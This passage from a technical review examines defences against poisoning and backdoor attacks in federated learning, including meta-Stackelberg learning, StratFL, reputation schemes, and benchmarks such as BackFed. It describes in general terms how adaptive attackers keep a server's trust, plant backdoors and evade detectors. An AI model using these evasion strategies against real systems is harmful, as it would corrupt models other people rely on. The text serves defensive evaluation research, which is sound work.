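Suppose defence A scores 70 against the best untargeted attack and 10 against the best backdoor, while defence B scores 60 and 50. If the server assigns a 90% probability to the untargeted attack and 10% to the backdoor, A averages 64 and B averages 59. The server therefore commits to A, which scores 10 instead of B's 50 if the attack is a backdoor.

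Li and colleagues instead let the server adapt once real training has begun. It looks for the starting policy θ that will do best after adaptation:

maximise over θ: E[ J(θ + η · ∇J(τ), φ*, ξ) ]

J is the server's expected total reward, and ξ is the attack type. The server observes a stretch of training τ under that attack, uses it to estimate the gradient ∇J, and moves its policy a step of size η along that gradient to increase J. φ* is the attacker's best response to the adapted policy.

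In the example, a defence C might score 68 against the untargeted attack and 45 against the backdoor once it had adapted. C's average of 65.7 is higher than A's, and C does much better than A against the backdoor.

The policy outputs three numbers each round:

- the length to which the server clips updates;
- the share of extreme values that the trimmed mean drops for each parameter;
- the setting of a post-training defence, which either caps the outputs of the network's neurons (neuron clipping) or removes suspicious neurons (pruning).

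The server applies the post-training defence to the finished model, or to the copy it gives a client that leaves early. The defence doesn't change the model the clients are training.

The server bases its decisions on the shared model alone, as in the group's earlier *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*. In the 2024 experiments, the policy's input is the last two hidden layers of that model. The policy has no belief or trust score for any client, so it can't single out a persistent attacker or gradually lower an honest client's score. The trimming step may still drop an honest client's unusual values every round.

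### Pre-training and adaptation

The server first trains its policy in a simulated federation of 10 clients. For CIFAR-10, it starts with 200 root images, makes 50,000 altered copies, and uses them to train a diffusion model that generates data for the simulated clients.

Pre-training uses Reptile. In each of 100 iterations, the server picks 10 attacks, adapts a separate copy of the policy to each one, and moves the starting policy to the average of the copies. On CIFAR-10, each simulated run lasts 500 rounds, so pre-training takes at least 500,000 simulated rounds to prepare for 1,000 real ones.

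Li and colleagues tested two versions of the defence. Meta-RL trains against fixed attacks. Meta-SG, the full Stackelberg version, trains against learned attacks that improve in response as the defence adapts.

On CIFAR-10, the server keeps adjusting the policy for the first 100 rounds of real training. It can't measure the true reward, so it estimates the reward from generated images and simulated triggers, and in some experiments from data reconstructed from the clients' updates.

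Without this adjustment, the policy fit the real run badly in one experiment. Under inner product manipulation on CIFAR-10, the complete method reached 68.6% accuracy, while the pre-trained policy without adaptation reached 12.8%, about the same as plain averaging with no defence (13.7%). A policy that adapted from a random starting point reached 37.6%. Pre-training was therefore useful, but only as a starting point for adaptation. The "real" run was also an experiment on a standard dataset, and a deployed system could differ from the simulator in more ways.

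The simulator's quality also depends on the root data. On handwritten digits under the same attack, accuracy was 89.5% with 100 root images, 85.5% with 60, and 69.0% with 20. The set of 20 images left out two of the ten digits. When about 70% of the root images came from one class, accuracy was 75.7%.

A server can avoid the simulator by training its policy during real federated learning. In He, Chen and Zhang's *FedAA*, the server first selects the clients whose models are closest to the others. A learned policy then sets their aggregation weights, and its reward is the combined model's accuracy on a clean validation set, such as 100 images of each digit. Learning from real clients removes the mismatch with simulated ones, but the policy has to explore on the model people will use, so its early mistakes affect that model. Like any measure of clean accuracy, the reward also doesn't detect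 backdoors.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Li and colleagues prove that their learning method reaches an approximate equilibrium in which, to a first approximation, neither side can gain more than a small amount ε by slightly changing its policy. This takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations, each using on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. Halving ε therefore takes 4 times as many iterations and 16 times as many samples in each, or 64 times as many samples in all. Either side could still do better with a very different policy.

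The proof assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss:

r_server = c · r_attacker + d, with c < 0

This is true for an untargeted attack. The server wants to minimise the model's loss and the attacker wants to maximise it, so c is −1 and d is 0.

The formula is false for a backdoor. Suppose two models are equally accurate on ordinary images, but only one contains the backdoor. Li and colleagues define the server's reward as minus the loss on ordinary data, so the server gets the same reward from both models. The attacker gets a higher reward from the one with the backdoor, so no negative c can make the formula true for both. Li and colleagues report almost exactly this case with FLTrust, where a backdoor attack raised attack success from 10.7% to 100% but barely changed accuracy, from 71.4% to 71.5%.

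The experiments appear to use a reward that also includes backdoor success, but the assumption still fails because a backdoor attacker also wants high accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose the server's reward is accuracy minus attack success, and the attacker's is accuracy plus attack success. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while attack success stays at 20%, both rewards rise by 10 points.

The proof simplifies the server's gradient by assuming that the server's and attacker's rewards are exactly opposed. When the server changes its policy, the attacker's best reply also changes. At the attacker's optimum, a small change in the attack has no first-order effect on the attacker's reward. Under the assumption, it has no first-order effect on the server's reward either, so the gradient can leave out the change in the attacker's reply. Against a backdoor, the omitted effect on the server's reward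 may be large, and the calculated gradient may lead the server to a worse policy.

The proof also assumes that a policy with a nearly zero gradient is close to the best one, which rules out false peaks and plateaus. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for this, though they cite experimental support from related work. Their complexity analysis covers a version of the algorithm that uses second derivatives, whereas the experiments used Reptile, which omits them to save computation. Even if every assumption held, the equilibrium would be that of the simulated game.

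Another result bounds how much the defence's performance can differ between the attacks it trained on and a new one. The bound depends on the total variation distance between training runs under the different attacks, which lies between 0 and 1. This distance can be 1 even for nearly identical attacks. If one attack always doubles its updates and another always multiplies them by 2.01, they never send the same numbers, so the distance is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 rounds, the bound is then at least 99. This is as large as the highest total reward the proof allows, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

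### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison used 100 clients with non-IID data, 10 of which took part in each round, and a server with 200 root images. The untargeted attacks used 10 malicious clients, and the ordinary backdoor attack used 5. In the distributed backdoor attack, 20 malicious clients each planted part of the trigger. Li and colleagues fixed the initial model and the random seeds, and don't report how much results vary between runs.

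The learned policy here is meta-RL. Each cell gives accuracy and then attack success after 500 rounds, in percent:

| Attack | FLTrust | Clipping and median | FLTrust and neuron clipping | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 / 10.7 | 52.8 / 12.1 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| Inner product manipulation | 68.3 / 10.5 | 51.7 / 12.2 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| Local model poisoning | 70.7 / 9.9 | 51.4 / 12.1 | 70.8 / 10.4 | 71.1 / 3.7 |
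| Backdoor | 71.5 / 100 | 52.0 / 53.4 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| Distributed backdoor | 70.1 / 80.5 | 49.4 / 62.6 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
| Manipulation and backdoor | 69.1 / 100 | 51.0 / 57.8 | 68.2 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 0.3 |
| Poisoning and distributed backdoor | 70.1 / 76.2 | 48.4 / 63.4 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

The learned policy was about as accurate as FLTrust, and its main advantage was against backdoors. It reduced the success rate of the ordinary backdoor attack to 1.4%, compared with 100% for FLTrust alone. FLTrust with neuron clipping reduced it to 10.6%, about the rate without any attack. The trigger was already ineffective at that point, so the further drop to 1.4% is not a meaningful improvement.

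However, the result for FLTrust with neuron clipping may be a copying error, because its accuracy and attack success both match the no-attack row to four decimal places. The combination probably works against this backdoor anyway, since it held attack success to 2.7% when the same backdoor was used alongside inner product manipulation.

The defences differed much more clearly against the distributed backdoor. It worked on 28.4% of triggered images with the learned policy, 80.5% with FLTrust, and 99.5% with FLTrust and neuron clipping. Li and colleagues also tried neuron clipping at several fixed settings. A loose setting left attack success at 99.8%, while a very tight one eliminated the backdoor but reduced accuracy to 25.2%. The learned policy was a much better compromise, although it didn't eliminate the backdoor.

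These conditions favour the learned policy, which had trained on all four attacks in the table and only had to handle them in a new federation, singly or in pairs. The comparison also doesn't include the same combination of clipping, trimming and post-training defence at fixed settings, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from learning and how much from combining three defences.

### Unfamiliar attacks and triggers

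Meta-SG, which trained against learned attacks, handled unfamiliar attacks better than Meta-RL, which trained against fixed ones. When faced with a learned untargeted attack, Meta-RL adapted slowly on handwritten digits and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10, while Meta-SG adapted quickly on both datasets. Meta-SG also did well against local model poisoning, which it had not trained on, and was only slightly worse than a version trained on it.

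Some of the unfamiliar attacks were probably easier to defend against than the familiar ones. On handwritten digits, meta-SG reached 86.5% accuracy against the learned attack it had trained on and 87.2% against an attack presented as new, which was a restricted version of the first with one adjustable number instead of three.

Meta-SG held the success rate of a learned backdoor attack on handwritten digits to 21.0%, compared with 99.0% for Krum. The attacker had trained against meta-SG's starting policy before the first round, but the defence could keep adapting after that.

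An unknown trigger was much harder to handle. In one CIFAR-10 test, the server knew the attacker's target class but not the trigger. It trained on artificial triggers generated to be as damaging as possible, then faced a fixed pattern it had never seen. Attack success was still nearly 50% at the end of training. When the server knew the trigger but not the target class, its defence was unstable because it sometimes guarded the wrong class. The backdoor almost disappeared only when the server knew both and had trained on the clients' true data, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may not be practical.

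They then let the server look for the missing information during real training. It reconstructed images from clients' updates and used Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern that makes the model assign images to a particular class. If a small pattern does this for many images, it may be the attacker's trigger. With these additions, the defence reduced the backdoor's effect by nearly 70% when the trigger was unknown.

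### Reconstructed data and privacy

Both defences give the server more information about clients by reconstructing some of the data that clients are meant to keep private. More accurate reconstruction leaves clients with less privacy.

Wang and colleagues argue that AdaAggRL protects privacy because 30 reconstruction steps and 16 images are too few to show recognisable detail. The defence doesn't seem to need good pictures. In their tests on handwritten digits under local model poisoning, accuracy was 95.5% with 10 reconstruction steps and 96.6% with 50.

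But the server sets the number of steps, and clients can't check it. A curious server could run thousands more steps on the same updates. Even a rough estimate could be sensitive if it revealed, for example, the mix of diagnoses at a clinic.

Li and colleagues go further, reconstructing 32 images per round with 10,000 steps and then removing noise from them. To protect clients, they blur or distort the images before using them. This hides detail from anyone who sees only the altered images, but not from the server, which produced the clearer ones. The server also obtains its root data from clients, either as a random sample of their data, according to the main text, or by reconstructing it from updates in the first 20 rounds, according to an appendix. Neither group measures how much private information its reconstructions reveal.

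Secure aggregation would block most of these methods. If the server received only the sum of ten clients' updates, any data it could reconstruct would be a mixture from all ten, and it could not tell which images came from which client. AdaAggRL could not calculate any of its four similarities for a particular client or lower that client's weight.

Meta-Stackelberg learning would lose less, because its policy takes the shared model as input. The server could still cap or remove neurons in the finished model, and search for a trigger using that model and its own images. Clients could clip their own updates and prove they had done so, as in *RoFL*. But the server could not use the trimmed mean, which needs each client's update.

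## StratFL and tests against attackers that adapt

The meta-Stackelberg defence was tested against attackers that had trained against it, but most defences are tested less severely. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About 40% of them used simplistic attacks, which can make a weak defence look strong. About 30% used only MNIST, which can have the same effect because poisoning does unusually little damage on that dataset whatever the defence.

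Many papers report testing an "adaptive" attack, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines the term strictly for research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a trained model err. Under that definition, the tester must build the attack after the defence is completely specified. The attacker may use everything it knows about the defence, limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about its knowledge and powers). If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

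Even an honest attempt to test a defence against adaptive attacks may miss the attack that works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and got past all of them. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and they concluded that the search for a good adaptive attack can't be automated.

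### Five kinds of test

Tests of federated defences differ in what the attacker knows and in what it can change during training:

| Kind of test | What the attacker knows | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | Its own data and the shared model, sometimes honest updates too | Repeat one method in every round |
| Fixed schedule | The same | Attack in a preset share of rounds and train honestly in the rest |
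| Attack fitted to a known rule | The server's rule, plus honest updates or an estimate of them | Choose each malicious update so that the rule accepts it |
| Attack trained in simulation | The defence and the training set-up, but not honest clients' data | Learn a plan for many rounds before real training starts |
| Attack that infers the server's trust | The shared models it receives, but not the server's trust scores | Change when and how strongly it attacks as evidence comes in |

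An attacker lower in the table isn't always more dangerous. An attacker that infers the server's trust may know less about the defence than one that trains in simulation. A well-chosen fixed attack can also do more harm than a crude attack that follows a schedule.

### A fixed schedule: FLARE

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) presents a reputation scheme for catching clients that alternate between honest and malicious behaviour. The server scores each client on whether its update points the same way as its past updates, how far the update lies from that round's average update, and how regularly and steadily the client responds. The client's reputation is a weighted sum of these scores. The server excludes clients whose reputation is below half of a threshold and includes the others in proportion to their reputation, which Younesi and colleagues call soft exclusion.

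A client's reputation rises by 0.05 for good behaviour and falls by 0.15 for suspicious behaviour. Younesi and colleagues argue that alternating doesn't pay, because an attack costs more than an honest round earns. But that depends on how often the client attacks. If the server recognises every attack, a client that attacks in a share p of rounds changes its reputation on average by

0.05 · (1 − p) − 0.15 · p

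per round, which is zero when p is 25%. The "adaptive" attacker in the experiments attacked in 30% of rounds, so it would lose 0.01 per round. At 20% it would gain 0.01. The experiments used only the 30% schedule, which is just frequent enough for the penalty to work. (The printed algorithm also recalculates reputation from the three scores whenever a client takes part, which would overwrite these steps.)

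The threshold varies too, falling by 0.05 for every tenth of the clients that look suspicious, so that the server doesn't exclude too many. This makes the scheme more lenient during a large attack than during a small one.

In experiments with 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, the schedule made little difference. The F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 0.787 under the scheduled attack and 0.790 under ordinary label flipping. The "A Little Is Enough" attack did far more damage, lowering the score to 0.293 on CIFAR-10 and 0.226 on SVHN, a set of street-view photographs of house numbers, although the score on MNIST was still 0.863.

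These scores seem to measure how well the model classifies images, although Younesi and colleagues describe them as measures of how well the server detects malicious clients. The paper reports a score of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 without any attack, when there are no malicious clients to detect. If the scores do measure classification, "A Little Is Enough" badly degraded the model itself, which would fit the rise in the model's loss on CIFAR-10 from 1.49 to 3.85.

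### Attackers that know the defence

Cao and colleagues designed their adaptive attack for FLTrust around a known rule. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a more recent attack, in which a coordinator directs all the malicious clients and knows the server's defence but sees no honest client's data or updates. The coordinator uses the clients it controls to estimate what honest updates look like. On MNIST, the attack cut accuracy from 92.62% to 9.22%, about the level of random guessing, even though the server used MUD-HoG, a filter that tracks each client's gradients over time.

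Shaaban and colleagues also propose a filter and a recovery method, which restored accuracy to about 90% with at most a twentieth of the computation that retraining needs. Under the 2018 definition, a test of the filter would need a coordinator that knows about it and plans around it.

In *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a backdoor attack in a simulation of the server's defence, using only the malicious clients' data. The backdoor worked on nearly 100% of triggered inputs within 100 rounds under both Krum and the median, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. In a test where the server used plain averaging and the attack stopped after 100 rounds, the backdoor still worked 80% of the time at round 300, while backdoors planted by three earlier attacks worked less than 40% of the time.

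These results assume that the attacker knows which defence the server uses and how many clients it samples. The clients' data was IID, so the attacker's own data was a good substitute for everyone else's. With non-IID data, the attacker's simulation would be less accurate, though defending would also be harder.

### Attackers that learn from the server's responses

Even if the server keeps its defence and trust scores secret, an attacker can learn from how the shared model changes. *Learning to evade* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the attacker's problem as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the server's trust in each client. With 20% of clients malicious, this attack cut accuracy on MNIST to 26.64% against MAB-RFL, a reputation-based defence. Accuracy was 92.71% under a static attack and 89.82% under an earlier adaptive attack.

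The three figures show how much the apparent strength of the defence depends on which attacks are tested. A developer who had tried only the first two would have concluded that the defence worked. In the new attack, the attacker plans ahead, alternating between honest and malicious rounds to balance damage now against the risk of losing trust later. Alternating in this way can stop the server's belief from settling on the truth, as the earlier calculation with suspicious signals showed.

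PoisonedFL, the attack in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), needs even less information. The attacker sees only the shared models and doesn't know the defence or any honest client's update. With 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, it raised the error on MNIST from 2.1% to 88.7% under the trimmed mean, from 3.4% to 88.7% under FLTrust and from 4.7% to 90.0% under FLDetector. Across five datasets and nine ways of combining updates, it left the model close to random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases.

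The malicious updates push the model in a consistent direction across rounds, so their effects add up, whereas those of earlier attacks partly cancelled out. This consistency also helps the attacker against FLDetector, which flags inconsistent clients. Xie and colleagues designed a defence to target this consistency, then adapted the attack to get past it with only a minor loss of effect.

*POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a backdoor attacker that controls fewer than 10% of clients and doesn't know how the server has set up its defence. The attacker learns during training which layers of the network to alter. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data with ResNet-18, the backdoor's average success rate over the last ten rounds was between 74% and 96% under six defences. Multi-Krum favoured the attackers, accepting malicious clients in 75% of rounds and honest ones in only 36%.

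A simple backdoor attack succeeded 89% of the time against FLTrust in the same setting, compared with 88% for the learned attack, so learning wasn't always necessary. The learned attack's reward comes from testing the attacker's own model before sending it. The server's response reaches the attacker only through the next shared model, so this attacker estimates trust less directly than the one Liu and colleagues describe.

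### StratFL: beliefs on both sides

StratFL, which Twarakavi and Nadendla published in October 2026, models an adaptive attacker as part of the defence's design. The server forms a belief about which clients are attacking, and the attacker forms a belief about how much weight the server gives to the clients under the attacker's control.

In each round, the attacker picks a strength a between 0 and 1, and a compromised client's gradient g becomes (1 − 2a) · g. When a is 0, the client is honest; at 0.5, it returns the shared model unchanged; and at 1, it reverses its gradient completely. The server gives each client k a weight sₖ between 0 and 1, divides the weights by their total, and uses the results to average the clients' models.

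The server chooses its weights to minimise the loss it expects on its own validation data:

minimise over s: E[ L(w(s, a), D_S) ]

Here w(s, a) is the combined model, D_S is the server's data, and the expectation uses the server's belief about a. The attacker wants a high loss on its own data D_A, but it also wants to keep the server's trust:

maximise over a: E[ L(w(s, a), D_A) ] − λ · E[ Σ (1 − sₖ) ]

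The last sum covers only the compromised clients, and λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. Suppose the attacker controls three clients, and a stronger attack would raise the loss by 0.5 but lead the server to cut each client's weight by 0.2. The penalty would be 0.6, so the stronger attack wouldn't be worth it.

Both objectives cover only the current round. StratFL is meant to counter an attacker who stays hidden until a good time to attack, but an attacker with this objective has no reason to give up damage now for more damage later. It holds back only because the objective penalises losing trust in the same round. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' POMDP plans over many rounds, so it would be a harder test of the same defence.

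### How the server updates its belief

The server starts from the idea that honest training should improve the model. At the start of a round, it measures the shared model's loss ℓ on its validation data, then measures the loss ℓₖ of each client's model. It expects an honest client to reduce the loss by at least 1%, and scores the client by

cₖ = σ(0.99 · ℓ − ℓₖ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 at zero. The average of a client's last five scores is pₖ, which Twarakavi and Nadendla define as the probability that the client is compromised.

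The formula seems to do the opposite, giving a higher "probability of being compromised" to a client that helps the model. If the shared model's loss is 1.0, an honest client that lowers it to 0.6 scores σ(0.39), or about 0.60, while a malicious client that raises it to 1.5 scores σ(−0.51), or about 0.38. These numbers make sense only if pₖ measures honesty, in which case the probability of compromise would be 1 − pₖ. The discussion of the results also gets the sign wrong, since it says that a stronger attack raises the score. The experiments probably used the correct direction, because a server that trusted the most damaging clients could not have got the reported results.

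The scores also become less informative as training goes on. If the shared model's loss has fallen to 0.05, an honest client with a loss of 0.04 scores 0.502 and an attacker with a loss of 0.08 scores 0.492. The attacker's loss is twice the honest client's, but their scores barely differ because the logistic function depends on absolute differences in loss, which are small here.

It is unclear how these scores become weights. According to the text, the server starts each weight at 1 and adjusts it by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. Lowering an attacker's weight to 0 within ten rounds would then take an average gradient of 10 per round, unless the server takes many steps in each round. The printed algorithm instead takes the weights directly from the belief update. With scores like 0.60 and 0.38, those weights would separate honest and malicious clients much less than in the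 reported experiments.

The validation test can misjudge two kinds of client, however the server calculates its weights. An honest client with non-IID data can return a model worse than the shared one, although Twarakavi and Nadendla write that only a compromised client can. For example, a client whose images show only two of the ten digits may well make the model worse at the other eight, and the server would penalize it for this in every round. A backdoor attacker can pass the test, because its model may still do better than the shared one on the clean validation data.

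The average covers only the last five scores, so once a client has behaved well for five rounds, its earlier attacks no longer count against it, however much damage they did.

### StratFL's results

Twarakavi and Nadendla compared StratFL with plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean, the median, FLTrust and FLANDERS on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 10 clients and 50 rounds. They varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%, and all malicious clients used the same attack strength in any given round. The data was split randomly, so it was IID. The server and the attacker each had 1,000 images of their own.

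On MNIST, every method stayed at about 99% accuracy with up to 40% of clients malicious. This includes plain averaging, so the attack was too weak in these cases to show whether any defence was useful. The reason is that IID clients compute roughly the same gradient g. If a share α of them attack with strength a, the average is about

(1 − 2aα) · g

With 40% of clients completely reversing their gradients, the average update still points the right way and is a fifth of its normal length, so training slows but continues. The damage is limited in this way because StratFL's attacker can't send longer updates.

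When 50% of clients were malicious, accuracy with the median and the trimmed mean fell to 10%, as expected for rules that need an honest majority. StratFL's accuracy stayed above 99% with up to 70% malicious clients, declined at 80% and reached 10% at 90%. Like FLTrust, StratFL can tolerate a malicious majority because the server has its own clean data.

The collapse at 90% is odd. Twarakavi and Nadendla explain that a single honest client provides too little information for learning, but that client holds up to 5,800 images of digits, enough to train a model that recognises most digits. They also report that the server's weights were almost exactly right by the end of training at high shares of attackers. If the nine malicious clients had weights near 0 and the honest one had a weight near 1, the shared model should have performed much better than chance.

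Twarakavi and Nadendla measure the error in the server's beliefs as the average over clients of (1 − sₖ − γₖ)², where γₖ is 1 for a malicious client and 0 for an honest one, so a perfect server would score 0. StratFL's error was below 0.03 by round 10 in every setting. It was largest, at about 0.01, with only one attacker among the ten clients. Twarakavi and Nadendla attribute that error to the single attacker. If so, the attacker's squared error is about 0.1, and the server was still giving it a weight of about 0.32, which left it roughly a third of its influence. One attacker in ten is the most plausible of the nine settings for a group of established institutions.

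On CIFAR-10, every method lost accuracy as the share of attackers rose. Twarakavi and Nadendla report that StratFL was the most accurate throughout and that FLTrust declined earlier, by the time attackers reached 50%. Elsewhere, however, they write that FLTrust is the only method that still works when most clients are malicious, and that it outperforms StratFL when the share of attackers is large. The second account may refer to MNIST, but the paper presents it as a result for both datasets.

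The StratFL paper discounts FLTrust's performance because FLTrust trains on data held by the server, "which is an unreasonable assumption in most FL deployments". StratFL doesn't train on the server's images, but it needs 1,000 of them to evaluate every client's model in every round. FLTrust did well with only 100, so the objection applies to StratFL as well.

Twarakavi and Nadendla plot the server's errors but not the strengths the attacker chose, so it is also hard to tell how much the attacker adapted. The attacker started at a strength of 0.5, where a compromised client returns the shared model, and changed its strength with a learning rate of 0.01. Reaching full strength by round 50 would take an average gradient of 1. They report that the attacker settled on a fixed strength once the server's weights had converged, which happened within ten rounds. The server therefore faced a constant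 attack, not an intermittent one, for most of the run.

None of the experiments included a backdoor. Twarakavi and Nadendla leave backdoors and data poisoning to future work, but adding them would require more than another experiment, because the belief update depends entirely on validation loss.

### What an adaptive test should report

Readers can't interpret a defence's success unless the paper describes the attacker in as much detail as the server. The paper should state whether the attacker knew the defence and its settings, whether it saw honest updates or only shared models, how many clients it controlled, and how often they took part. It should also report what the attacker did. A record of attack strengths in StratFL, or of the share of malicious rounds in a reputation scheme, would show whether the attacker found a clever strategy or barely changed its initial one.

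Evaluators should attack the final version of the defence in more than one way. Khan and colleagues recommend combining attacks tailored to the defence with the strongest existing ones. Evaluators should then report the worst result in each setting. Suppose one attack leaves accuracy at 60% on IID data and 80% on non-IID data, while another leaves it at 80% and 60%. Accuracy averages 70% under each attack, but an attacker who picks the stronger attack for each setting reduces it to 60% in both.

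Comparing attackers can also show that a tester has failed to find the strongest attack. An attacker with more information can ignore it, so it should never do worse than one with less. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, five attacks that used every honest client's update raised the error to at most 6.8%, while PoisonedFL raised it to 88.7% without using any of those updates. The trimmed mean had looked safe because the better-informed attacks used their information badly. If a less-informed attacker does more damage in an experiment, the tester should improve the better-informed one before drawing conclusions about the defence.

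*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) recommends reporting an attack's effectiveness, its stability and its effect on ordinary accuracy, instead of a single figure from the end of training. Stability matters because a backdoor that works in round 40 but fades by round 50 would look harmless in the final figure, even though anyone who used the model in between would have been exposed. Evaluations should also report how many honest clients the defence excluded.

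Two reference runs make the other results easier to interpret. A run with no defence shows whether the attack does any harm. In StratFL's tests on MNIST, it did none with up to 40% of clients malicious. A run in which the server is given the attackers' identities, like the one Xhemrishi and colleagues included for FedGT, shows how much accuracy a perfect detector could save. Such a run would have shown whether StratFL collapsed with one honest client in ten because it had too little data, as Twarakavi and Nadendla suggest, or because it trusted the wrong clients.

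## Independent benchmarks and the conditions of deployed systems

Researchers who propose a defence also choose the attacks, settings and rival methods for its first test. Independent benchmarks test many defences under the same conditions, and several defences that did well in their own papers do much worse in these benchmarks. The benchmarks differ from deployed systems, where attackers may control far fewer clients and the server may see a given client only once.

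### Seventeen defences under the same attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. Eight attacks manipulate updates, and seven falsify training data, though some of those seven also manipulate the update. The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, IID and non-IID data (Dirichlet parameter 0.5), and two training methods, one with much longer local training. This gives 15 × 17 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round.

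These are results for nine of the defences and for plain averaging, in percent, averaged over the attacks, data splits and training methods:

| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Attack success under data poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
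| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 | 81.2 | 63.1 |

DnC ("divide and conquer") finds the direction in which updates differ most and drops the clients furthest along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips those in the main group and adds noise.

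FLTrust was the best defence against model poisoning on both datasets, helped by root data from the same distribution as the clients' data. But data poisoning succeeded against it 46.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 2% for the backdoor in FLTrust's own paper. Krum and Multi-Krum were the best defences against data poisoning on CIFAR-10, but did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning on MNIST. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues included an attack built to get past Krum. FLAME never came first but was among the best five of the 17 in every column.

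Six of the 17 defences were less accurate than plain averaging under model poisoning on MNIST. Bucketing was the worst, although it is meant to help robust rules cope with non-IID data. On non-IID MNIST, its accuracy was 26.4% and 29.5% with the two training methods, compared with 47.0% and 56.5% for plain averaging.

Some well-known attacks also did less harm than expected. "A Little Is Enough" reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%, while sending random noise reduced it to 50.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack's formula produced too small a shift on this dataset, so an attacker would have to tune it by hand. A defence tested only against the untuned version would look robust even if it were weak.

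On non-IID data, only FLTrust kept average accuracy near 80% under model poisoning, and the next best defences managed about 66%. For data poisoning, Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy and attack success in one score:

accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack + 1 − attack success

The score combines accuracy and resistance to backdoors, and its maximum is normally 2. The best defences scored about 1.8 on IID data and 1.6 on non-IID data. The score alone doesn't show whether a defence lost accuracy or let a backdoor through. A score of 1.5 could mean full accuracy with a backdoor that works half the time, or half the normal accuracy with no working backdoor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data.

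### Different results when the server samples clients

*BackFed* tests backdoors under conditions closer to those of a large system. On CIFAR-10, 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, and the server picks 10 clients at random each round. The Dirichlet parameter is the same as in the other benchmark. In the basic attack, malicious clients stamp a fixed pattern on 20 of every 64 training images for 300 rounds.

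In the last 30 rounds of the attack, the backdoor worked on 84.2% of triggered images with FLAME, compared with 58.2% with plain averaging. In rounds with attackers, only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME flagged were malicious. Flagging clients at random would have been more accurate, since about 15% of the participants in those rounds were malicious on average.

FLDetector missed four out of five malicious updates, and 60% of the updates it flagged were honest. Both figures were identical for all five attacks, which suggests that what it flagged hardly depended on the attack. It relies on a client's recent history, and here a client took part only once every ten rounds on average.

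Multi-Krum did best, catching 83% of malicious updates and cutting attack success to 12.2%. However, the benchmark gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't have.

The trimmed mean raised attack success to 82.6%, well above its level under plain averaging. Part of that gap may come from the server's learning rate, which scales each round's change to the shared model. *BackFed* sets it to 0.1 for methods that have one, and at that rate a backdoor develops and fades slowly. This would fit how long attack success stayed above 50% after the attack stopped, which was 263 rounds under plain averaging and 20 under the trimmed mean.

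Attacks that optimise the trigger were much harder to stop. One of them, IBA, succeeded 100% of the time against Multi-Krum and nearly every other defence. But its triggers fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any client had sent a poisoned update. Filtering updates can't remove that part of the attack, because it exploits a weakness of the clean model.

### Errors in the attacks

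*BackFed* also reports mistakes in published attack code. The code for A3FL, another attack with an optimised trigger, let pixel values fall outside the valid range, and the attack became much weaker once the benchmark corrected this. The code for 3DFed miscalculated distances in one of the defences it was meant to evade, which made that defence worse at detecting malicious updates. Neurotoxin's code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data.

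The distributed backdoor attack splits a trigger among several clients. The original paper compared four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, with one attacker who had the whole trigger. It attributed the four attackers' better result to splitting the trigger, although the number of attackers also differed.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, ran the missing comparison, in which all four attackers use the whole trigger. Adding attackers raised attack success in all 30 settings, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. When the split-trigger and whole-trigger versions had the same chance to tune their training, the effect of splitting ranged from −16.5 to +18.5 points. Splitting helped most when the pieces were in the corners of the image, and didn't consistently help with the compact layout of the original attack.

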